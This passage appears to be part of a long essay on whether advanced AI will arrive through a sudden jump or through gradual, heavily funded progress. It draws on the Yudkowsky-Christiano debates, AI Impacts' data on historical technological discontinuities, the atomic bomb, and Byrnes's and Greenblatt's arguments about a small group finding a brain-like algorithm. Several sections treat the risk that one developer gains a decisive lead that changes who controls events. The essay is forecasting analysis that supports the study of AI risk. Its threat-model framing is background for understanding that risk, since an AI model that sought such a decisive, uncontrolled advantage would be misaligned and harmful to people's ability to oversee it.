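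A reader of the second conversation illustrated the same disagreement with a steam locomotive. With a part missing, it moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h. Once the part is fitted, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever travelling steadily at 20. Another reader replied that engines had predecessors, which were slow, wasteful and good for little except pumping. Both are right, because the first was describing one machine with a part removed and the second a whole line of machines. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that whole industries "do sometimes make some money along the way" to their most advanced product, even though individual companies like Amazon have no smaller equivalent.

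The effort prediction is mainly about industries. Investors can put money into AI because many earlier products made a profit, even if the decisive system has no close predecessor. The historical record supports this prediction for steam, computing and digital money, and for flight once the Flyer existed. But a decisive system would be a product, and its owner could use it without waiting for the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky's examples therefore count more against the steadiness prediction than against the effort prediction, since they show how much one product can gain from a small lead in ideas.

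Christiano also suggested a test that compares the value of what research produces with what the research cost, so no one has to argue about which earlier technology was the predecessor. He would be surprised if the value were far greater than the cost, but not if it were ten times the cost in a case picked because it worked well. People can still disagree about which research to count.

### Coding assistants

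In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to apply their views to Codex. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, and that the next-best coding assistant hadn't been useful. Christiano answered that Codex wasn't useful yet either. He thought jumps are larger when developers build the first version only after it would be a really big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before then. He was right about coding tools, since Codex was a weak product that other developers improved on for years.

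Christiano guessed that income from Codex would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. If it had started at $10 million in 2021, it would have reached $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. Others were much more optimistic. In the discussion of *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, from about the same time, one person calculated that Codex would bring in about $1 billion a year if 10% of GitHub's 60 million users paid $15 a month. That person put this at about a thousand times the cost of creating Codex, which would have been a huge surprise by Christiano's test.

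Christiano's guess was much too low. Anthropic announced that Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025 and more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. Income would have had to double about every seven months to grow from $10 million to $2.5 billion in that time, and this counts only one company's product. The total has probably risen a lot since, given Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

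It is harder to say who was right about the shape of the growth. Yudkowsky suggested a bet that Christiano would win if income from AI coding followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but they never agreed on how to measure this. Claude Code's income went from nothing to $1 billion a year within a year of its launch, which looks like a jump. However, programmers had been paying for GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant built on Codex, since 2022, so Claude Code entered an existing market. Most AI developers report their coding income only as part of larger totals, so outsiders can't plot its growth across the industry.

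Yudkowsky had also said that he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and most programmers adopted it. He deserves little credit for allowing for what happened, because he allowed for almost every other outcome too. Christiano made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and he did get the amount wrong.

Coding assistants are clearly cruder predecessors of the engineering part of automated AI research. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, the 2021 Codex completed lines of code, while the later product of the same name takes on whole tasks that developers delegate to it. AI companies use these tools in their own research, and selling them helps to pay for more of it. The Newcomen engine followed the same pattern. It did a narrow job badly, but well enough that customers kept paying while engineers improved it.

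Coding assistants are a weaker predecessor for the rest of research, such as choosing questions and judging results, which agents still did badly in 2026. The history of steam leaves open whether improving them will be enough. Newcomen's engine moved too unevenly to drive machinery directly, and reducing its fuel use wouldn't have fixed this. Engineers needed separate inventions to make steam drive machinery smoothly, including James Pickard's crank and flywheel in 1780 and Watt's double-acting engine in 1782. If research judgement also needs a separate invention, coding assistants will have attracted the money but may be a poor guide to when that invention will come.

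### How people choose the examples

The historical argument would be stronger if somebody had drawn industries at random and checked which ones began with crude versions, but no study seems to have done this. Writers usually start with technologies that turned out to be important, and historians know much more about the predecessors of these technologies than about those of failed ones.

The claim is that technologies with large effects usually had cruder predecessors, so those technologies are the right sample. Leaving out failures is therefore less of a problem than it first appears. It would be a serious problem for the reverse inference, that a crude version in use will grow into something important. DigiCash, for example, was in use but went bankrupt. So the existence of coding assistants doesn't guarantee that automated AI research will follow.

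The more serious problem is that the list of successes leaves out technologies that arrived nearly complete. Economists call inventions such as steam power and electricity *general purpose technologies*. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists eight of them in five waves since 1770, from steam power to the internet. Under the definition it adopts, such a technology must initially have much scope for improvement and must later come into wide use, so everything on the list started out crude by definition. The paper also notes that most people don't count nuclear weapons as a general purpose technology, despite their effect on war, which keeps the best-known exception to this pattern off the list.

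Yudkowsky suggested that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. Christiano replied that nobody had hand-picked the examples. He said that he and others had looked at all the cases they could find, and that hardly anyone could name one resembling what Yudkowsky expected from AI. This is a reasonable defence, but a search by interested people is not a random sample. Researchers who have counted sudden jumps in technology have the opposite bias, because they started with cases where somebody already suspected a jump.

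The steam-engine data that Nuvolari and colleagues use come closer to a full count, though they cover engines, not industries. The historians John Kanefsky and John Robey tried to record every steam engine built in Britain in the 18th century, successful or not, but their list misses small engines that left no records. If crude versions leave fewer records than successful ones, historians will tend to undercount a technology's earlier versions, and the pattern of cruder predecessors would be stronger than it looks.

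In a later conversation among Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, questioned whether any such record matters. Whether there is an algorithm, different from current methods, that can do scientific reasoning as well as people without enormous computing power is a fact about the world, and he didn't see why a long history of inventions with small effects should bear on it. This is a strong objection to using history to rule out a sudden advance, but a weaker one to the effort prediction, which is mainly about how people spend money. What investors did when a crude but useful machine went on sale is evidence about that, whatever algorithms remain undiscovered.

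## Which technologies jumped, and had people invested in them first?

Steam engines improved over two centuries, but some technologies have gained more in one step than in the previous hundred years. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the most thorough search for such steps, the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and kept adding cases until 2020. It wanted to know how often technologies jump, to give forecasters a starting point for AI. It didn't systematically check whether people had invested heavily before each jump, but the cases are well enough known to attempt this.

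### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers asked the public for examples of abrupt progress and offered a bounty for good ones. They chose measures for each technology, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical records. For each new record, they estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then. The size of a jump is the time that the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the time it actually took:

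jump = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier gain per year − years between the records

Superconductors, for example, carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and a higher limit makes them easier to use. The record limit had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 a new ceramic reached about 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached about 93. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate. It took one year, so AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 140 years. When a measure grows exponentially, the researchers use its growth rate in the same way.

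The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They also call a jump *robust* if they judge that it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on which past trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But those warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along it, and about forty years passed before anybody built a larger one.

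### How many jumps there were

AI Impacts found 63 events that caused jumps. Ten caused large, robust jumps, five caused robust jumps of moderate size, and 48 caused jumps that might only reflect a noisy or patchy record. People often quote AI Impacts as having found either ten jumps or 63, depending on whether they count only the events with large, robust jumps. The 63 events produced 88 jumps in total, because one event can break the trend on several measures at once.

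Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, and 20 had a jump of some kind. Katja Grace, who led the research, gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The percentages are out of 38.

These rates are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore describes them as a loose upper bound. However, the records for some trends cover only a short period, which could bias the rates downward.

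The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. In *Added techprior database* (2020), he went through 50 technologies from Wikipedia, including condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big.

Sempere worked quickly, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and noted that he knew little about several of the fields. He assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test of being large and robust, which leaves four technologies, or 8% of the list. That fraction has some support, since AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies and found large robust jumps in three. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many, but he also thought the stricter test excluded real jumps with poor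 records, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. From 1939, physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was plausible, and the US Army took charge of building one in 1942. It tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later.

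The Manhattan Project cost an estimated $20–26 billion in 2014 dollars, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. About 90% went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium. The workforce peaked at around 125,000 in 1944, and annual spending peaked at about 0.4% of American output. AI companies now spend $100–150 billion a year on AI research, about the same share of American output, though foreign companies account for some of it.

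Before the Second World War, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so it was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight, even counting the casing. By 1960, the best bombs were 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

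AI Impacts estimates that the 1945 jump in explosive power, from nuclear weapons, equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Gunpowder, from around the year 800, has about half the power of TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 had about 1.8 times TNT's power. That is 1.85 doublings in about 1,140 years, or one every 620 years. At that rate, the 11.3 doublings from 1.8 to 4,500 times TNT's power would take about 7,000 years. A straight-line trend, or one that ignores gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

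The reason is mostly physical. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together, while a nuclear bomb releases energy stored in the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. Grace (2015) found in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear sources typically hold about a hundred thousand times more energy than chemical ones of the same weight. Even the poorest nuclear source holds about a thousand times more than the richest chemical one, and no known material falls between them.

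A new source of energy can still perform poorly at first, as it did in jet-powered cars. The first ones to beat ordinary racing cars were only slightly faster. The bomb was different because a nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. If there is too little uranium or plutonium, or if it is too spread out, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Grace concluded that even if people had worked on nuclear weapons a little every year for centuries, they would have gone from no bomb to a very powerful one.

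One reader objected that small nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, whose warhead had the force of as little as 10 tons of TNT. But the warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. It also came years after the first bombs, and it isn't clear that a weak bomb would have been any easier to build in 1945.

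In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, gives more weight to the circumstances. He writes that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, and calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows. He thinks that without the war, the secrecy and the shortage of uranium and plutonium, its designers would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon. A reader strongly disagreed in the paper's discussion, arguing that obtaining enough material was the hardest part and that anyone who had enough could make a devastating bomb.

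Korzekwa answered that a crude device could have been too large or heavy to carry in an aircraft. He also pointed out that the laser's physical advantage over other lights is at least as great as the bomb's over TNT, yet the first laser was not very useful because people could cheaply build one, learn from it and build another. The physics explains why no feeble nuclear explosion came first, while Korzekwa's argument explains why the first device was so close to a usable weapon.

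The atomic bomb mattered because one aircraft could now destroy a city, but it was not a jump on every measure. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional plutonium bomb cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with the cost of the whole project included. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. This comparison favors TNT because it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb, but nuclear explosions were clearly not dramatically cheaper at first.

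The atomic bomb only partly fits the effort prediction. Heavy investment did come before the decisive weapon, but only by about three years, and no weaker nuclear weapon had already had anything like the same effect. Nobody had turned down the chance to invest earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, the money came late because even physicists generally didn't think nuclear weapons were possible a few years before the first bombs, and once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national output.

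### Eight jumps compared

The table below covers seven of the ten large robust jumps and the printing press, which Sempere counts as big but AI Impacts doesn't consider robust. The sizes are AI Impacts' figures. The last two columns are broad judgements based on each technology's history.

| Jump | Size on its measure | Had people invested heavily in the technology first? | Did a cruder predecessor already have a large effect? |
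|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press, about 1450 | Unclear; book production later doubled every 43 years instead of every 104 | No | Yes, woodblock printing in East Asia |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 years in ship size, or 11–13 on the steeper curve | Yes, in steamships and warships | Yes, smaller steamships |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years in the speed of a short message | Partly, mostly in telegraphs on land | Yes, telegraphs on land |
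| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 years in altitude | Yes, in artillery | Yes, ordinary heavy guns |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years in crossing speed | Yes, during the First World War | Yes, military aircraft |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 years in power for its weight | Yes, for about three years | No |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years in the speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | Yes, in German, Soviet and American rockets | Partly, the German V-2 |
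| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | 140 years in temperature | No, very little in ceramics | Partly, colder superconductors in hospital scanners |

The two columns often differ. The bomb had heavy investment but no cruder predecessor, while the printing press had cruder predecessors but little investment. Block printers had produced books in East Asia for centuries, and Europe employed many scribes, but hardly anybody was paid to find a better way of copying text. So a cruder version can have a large effect for a long time without attracting much money to improve it. This weakens the argument that AI will attract heavy investment because technologies usually start with crude versions, but it doesn't affect the evidence that companies are already spending on AI research.

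The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from around 30 kelvin to around 125 in about two years, once researchers turned to new ceramics. Colder superconductors were already useful, and governments and companies had paid for decades of research on them, but mostly on metals and alloys. Physicists also thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Investment therefore came before the jump if the field is defined as all superconductors, but not if it is defined as only ceramic ones.

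Heavy investment came before five of the eight jumps, so it clearly doesn't prevent every jump. Two of them happened because the technology first had to pass a threshold on something other than the measure that jumped. For the speed of crossing the Atlantic, that threshold was range. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were much faster. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed that year in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

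Similarly, a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it reaches roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft on that route in 1945 averaged 288 knots. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, and the first one with enough range had to far exceed the transatlantic speed record. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this.

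Other jumps happened because someone was willing to pay for an extreme design, and most of these didn't change much at once. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate and its shells were small. Germany probably wanted it more to frighten Parisians than to destroy targets, and nobody was competing to reach higher altitudes. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and its owners never filled its holds. The 1858 telegraph cable failed within weeks, and it took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

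The table can't show how often investment makes progress smooth, because every case in it is a jump. Some heavily funded technologies did progress smoothly. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the energy of particle accelerators, or in the amount of data that transatlantic cables carry. But nobody has compared how much effort went into each of the trends, and Grace lists this as a question for future work.

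The closest evidence on prior investment comes from comparing two kinds of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature that wasn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and together they had 73 jumps, 32 of them large. Six tracked roughly how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a gin could clean, and together they had two jumps, neither of them large. This fits the idea that people work harder on what they care about and so make steadier progress on it. The evidence is only suggestive, because six trends are very few and several of the other sixteen overlap. Four of those sixteen measured the height of structures, some going back thousands of years.

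### A base rate for AI

A *base rate* is how often something happens in similar cases. AI Impacts offers several. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade. But many of the trends include long periods when technology hardly changed, so this is probably too low for a field that moves as fast as AI.

The share of progress that came from jumps is a better guide. In an average trend, large robust jumps made up about 14% of total progress. If AI were a typical trend, it would have about a 14% chance of reaching any particular level of ability, including a decisive one, during such a jump. Correcting for the choice of trends lowers this figure. Large robust jumps appeared in 32% of AI Impacts' trends but in perhaps 8% of Sempere's technologies, and reducing the 14% in proportion gives 3.5%. A sensible range is therefore roughly 3%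 to 14%.

Sempere's guess for AI falls inside that range. In 2020 he put the chance that AI would ever have a large robust jump at about 30%. If it was going to have one, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at 2%. Together these give about a 5.5% chance over ten years. He said he hadn't reached these numbers in a principled way.

The same yardstick is hard to apply to AI because AI is improving so quickly. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a ten-year jump in effort would be a 59,000-fold increase. Yet an advance worth two or three years of progress could give one developer a decisive lead, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a jump. Advances of that size are surely more common than the large ones, but these studies don't estimate how often they happen. Christiano estimates AlphaGo's lead at about ten years, which would only just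 have counted as a moderate jump.

Some features of AI suggest a lower rate. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, and companies now spend heavily on it, so they have probably found many of the easy improvements. AI researchers have also long known what they are trying to build, unlike the physicists of 1938. The few AI trends AI Impacts measured were fairly smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. Nor did image recognition with AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for that task. Two trends are very little evidence, though, and the one for images covered only a few years.

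AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the main arguments for a higher rate and finds none of them convincing, though it calls the question open. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, and finding it would improve AI enormously at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and these have rarely caused jumps. This is reasonable for inventions in general, but intelligence could still be an exception.

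Another argument for a jump is that the developer of one very capable system can quickly run many copies of it. This is true of all software, and it rarely causes a jump, because each copy usually replaces something only slightly worse. A new audio player, for example, replaces an older one that people already have. Copying would therefore enlarge a jump that had some other cause, but wouldn't create one. This reasoning depends on a cruder AI already being in wide use, which is now true for coding but not for judging which research to pursue.

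At some point, a small improvement in ability may also become far more valuable. AI Impacts replies that if developers could see such a prize ahead, they would spend more and more to reach it, until the cost cancelled most of the gain. The atomic bomb fits this argument well, since it was far more powerful than TNT but no cheaper for the same explosive power. But the argument is about the developer's profit. The United States spent heavily on the bomb, and that expense did nothing to protect Japan. A decisive AI system could likewise bring its developer little profit and still change who controls events.

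The group made this assessment when it had verified only about five jumps, and it called the base rate extremely low. After the larger count, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She also noticed that they often mark the start of faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The superconductor temperature record, for example, went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7. If AI jumps, other developers may have little time to catch up before the next advance.

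Korzekwa thinks AI is unlikely to follow the usual pattern of new technologies. If it did, he writes, important new abilities would appear first in fairly poor systems, except in something like a multi-billion-dollar state project, whose first version could already be dangerous or strategically valuable. By his reasoning about the laser, the cost of trying again matters more than total spending. AI developers currently try again often, since they use most of their research compute for experiments and only about a tenth for final training runs. They would be more like the Manhattan Project if a single attempt used most of their chips, or if they kept the weaker versions secret.

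## Could a small group with a new method get there first?

The strongest objection to relying on the prediction that heavy investment will come first is that a small group might build a decisive AI system with a method the large companies have overlooked. The large companies' spending would then have given no warning of it. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, took a visible share of a rich country's output.

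Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected people to build AGI deliberately, but they disagreed about how large and widespread the investment would be. Christiano wrote that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily, and he imagined an industry spending trillions. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected AGI to arrive as a by-product of other work, since it should be easier to build on purpose than by accident. He thought a research project would produce a prototype far more advanced than anything on sale, and he could imagine one project putting $1 billion into a neglected area of research before anybody else had put in $100 million.

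In the comments under the second transcript, Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, though unlikely within five. But he expected a new method to start out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method overtakes the old. In a large field, people usually notice earlier and invest a significant fraction of what the old method gets, so observers can see the new method catching up. Another reader with a similar view thought this would give at least three years' warning.

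A critic answered that early cars got little attention for years because they were crude, which left a lot of room for fast improvement once people invested in them, and that someone who had invested in horses would have learned nothing useful from economic statistics. Christiano replied that cars replaced horses slowly, after many bad cars. The dates support him, since Karl Benz patented his car in 1886 and the number of horses in the United States kept rising until the 1910s. But a long overlap helps only if the new method has to compete in the market before it becomes decisive.

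### Chimpanzees and humans

The main evidence that a hidden, widely useful design could exist is the human brain. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the effect on the world. Natural selection adds a limited number of genes to a species, and few separate humans from chimpanzees. Yet brains that evolved for chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting other people were general enough to build nuclear power plants. If a fairly small change to a brain can add so many abilities at once, a fairly small change to an AI system might do the same, and whoever found it would not need to have outspent the industry.

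Yudkowsky called Christiano's answer, that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason AI might develop differently but doesn't show that AI will develop smoothly. He thought no animal with 95% of human generality appeared on the way to humans because of how the underlying abilities work, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. He allowed that current AI, which learns shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, might go through more intermediate stages.

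The two arguments are compatible. Developers who want general ability will adopt a design that provides it as soon as they find one, but wanting it doesn't help them know where to look. Much therefore depends on what changed between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano guessed that it was mainly the number of neurons. He pointed out that brain size had been growing faster and faster among primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains useful was present long before humans.

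Yudkowsky thought better brain design had made extra neurons worth having. If size alone were enough of an advantage, he argued, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. Elephant brains are three to four times as heavy as ours, but Cotra and Christiano answered that elephants have far fewer synapses (connections between neurons). Christiano added that much of an elephant's brain controls its large body.

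Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether he would change his mind about AI if the difference between human and other brains turned out to be mostly size, and he agreed that this would be a very different world. The AI equivalent of a larger brain is more computing power, which favours the biggest spenders, whereas a small group could find a change in design. Since 2021, developers have gained a great deal from scale, which fits Christiano's picture of AI but doesn't show how human brains came about.

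The comparison is at least a good check on arguments that claim too much. One objection in the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* was that if smooth progress and efficient brains ruled out a leap by AI, they should also have ruled out the human leap over other animals. Another forecast in the thread has better software improving AI perhaps a hundredfold over 6 to 12 months before slow hardware progress becomes the limit, which is more moderate than some stories of a ten-thousandfold gain within days.

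### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives a detailed version of the objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He doesn't argue for this premise in the essay. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered algorithm like the one in the human brain.

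Byrnes points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a small genome. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them can learn a new trade without an engineer redesigning them. LLM developers, by contrast, often gather data or build practice environments for each kind of job.

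Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². One reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025, so Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

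He also expects very little warning. Going from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to a superintelligent one might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as involving millions. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week. His estimate doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would only shorten the time further. He expects the new method to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years."

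Christiano's economic argument depends on somebody making money from a slightly worse system first, and this scenario also removes that step. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, which had to learn Go from scratch, so most of the work would come before the system did anything impressive. By then its developers would gain more from improving it than from selling it, and with such low computing costs they would hardly need investors. Heavy investment in LLMs may also delay investment in a rival method, which can't attract much attention or revenue until it does something LLMs can't.

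Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Few people were paid to improve suitcases, so that example is weak evidence about a crowded field. His comparison to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is stronger. It has long carried a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame, yet mathematicians could still be missing a short, elegant proof.

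He also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. So this area of research is not neglected in the ordinary sense, although little of that money was meant to build AI. If so much research hasn't found the algorithm, it may be simple once known but hard to find. That makes any particular small group less likely to succeed soon, though one might eventually.

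### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast of a modest speed-up in 2026 proved too low, wrote the most detailed reply in the discussion of the essay. He argues that somebody will have a worse version of the brain-like algorithm before anybody has the complete one. The worse version will probably need far more computing power than the brain, so it will first become useful on a large cluster. He expects someone to use such a cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

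If the first version of a new method were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, as in Greenblatt's illustration, a training run equal to a human lifetime of learning would cost about $200 million instead of $200,000. A large company or a well-funded start-up could pay that, but a small group without major funding couldn't.

Closing a thousandfold gap might also take years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms have made language models more than 10,000 times as efficient in their use of computing over the past decade. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half years. Byrnes replied in a note added in July 2026 that people somewhat misread this history. He attributed the long series of small gains to LLMs' dependence on data and computing, which he said a brain-like system wouldn't share.

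Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core would be quick to find. He thought a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took many years of research to develop. Developers could also combine an early brain-like system with an LLM, or train it partly by imitation, to get something useful sooner. Byrnes thought imitation would hinder such a system, much as a student who reflexively repeats a teacher's words learns less than one who asks what they mean.

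Another reader argued that because evolution improves things only by small steps that each help, the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts, perhaps 20 innovations, that were each useful when added. An AI with only some of them would then be a weaker AGI that took a lot of work to finish. Someone else replied that copying differs from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply if AI researchers copy the brain, but a weaker one if they rediscover its methods by experiment, because experimenters keep what works.

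One LessWrong commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported the most controversial claim, that a little-watched group would get there suddenly. The complaint is fair, and Byrnes himself says he doesn't expect to convince sceptics. Events since June 2025 have also counted against part of his view. He expected LLMs to remain everyday productivity aids for researchers, like search engines and code editors. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace is hard to reconcile with that, though agents have failed at open-ended research, as he would predict.

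Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. This is much narrower than the essay's scenario, which allows up to two years, so the 3% is not an estimate of the probability that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of an algorithmic jump worth at least two years of progress before AI fully automates its own research, and about 20% for one before AI is far beyond human ability.

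He also estimated how much the investment boom should change people's minds. Those who expected a gradual takeoff had predicted massive investment before very powerful AI, while the small-group view implied almost nothing about investment either way. He thought the boom favoured the gradual view by about two to one, which is evidence for it but not enough to settle the dispute. On that estimate, someone who had been undecided should now give the small-group view about a 33% chance, and someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure.

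### Where new methods have come from

AI methods have changed several times since 2017. The table shows who made the discoveries in five well-known cases and how quickly others caught up. The transformer is the network design behind LLMs, diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and Mamba is an alternative to the transformer. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering.

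| Method | Discoverer | Computing used | Early use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Google | 8 chips for 3.5 days | OpenAI's first GPT, a year later |
| GPT-3 (very large language model), May 2020 | OpenAI | About 3 × 10²³ operations | Huawei and Naver, about a year later |
| High-quality diffusion models, June 2020 | University of California, Berkeley | One machine, comparable to 8 chips | OpenAI, 11 months later |
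| Mamba, December 2023 | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | University-scale experiments | AI21 Labs, under four months later |
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | DeepSeek's R1, four months later |

Two of the five methods came from universities, and a university could have afforded the computing behind the transformer, so Yudkowsky is right that a good idea needn't cost much. But none of the five changed the world at the scale its discoverers tested. The transformer began as a moderate improvement in machine translation, and training GPT-4 took nearly a million times as much computing as training the original transformer. Christiano's description fits well, since the early versions were modest and large companies adopted the methods before they became very important.

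GPT-3 is the closest real case to Yudkowsky's scenario, because OpenAI scaled up language models before richer companies did, including Google, which had invented the transformer design that GPT-3 used. OpenAI gained a lead of a year or more, but it wasn't decisive. Rivals caught up with o1 faster, even though OpenAI had not published how it worked. These are famous successes, and the table would not include a method that its inventors kept completely secret.

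*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* helps explain why large companies have benefited most. Only a minor share of the efficiency gains is independent of scale. The rest grows with the size of the training run, so an improvement that barely matters on eight chips may matter a lot on 10,000. This suggests that a small group could discover an important method without realizing it. However, the finding is about methods that the industry kept, and an industry with huge clusters tends to keep methods that work well on them. A method that works best on one chip might be missing from the data because nobody has found it.

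Progress in older fields has also been mostly gradual. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical optimisation. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and that most improvements were small enough to form a fairly smooth curve over several years. Grace thought her sample probably overstated typical progress, because people notice fields that are improving quickly. Christiano guessed that about a tenth of the progress on algorithms people care about comes in big jumps, which is too much to ignore if one jump could be decisive.

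### DeepSeek and the companies betting on other methods

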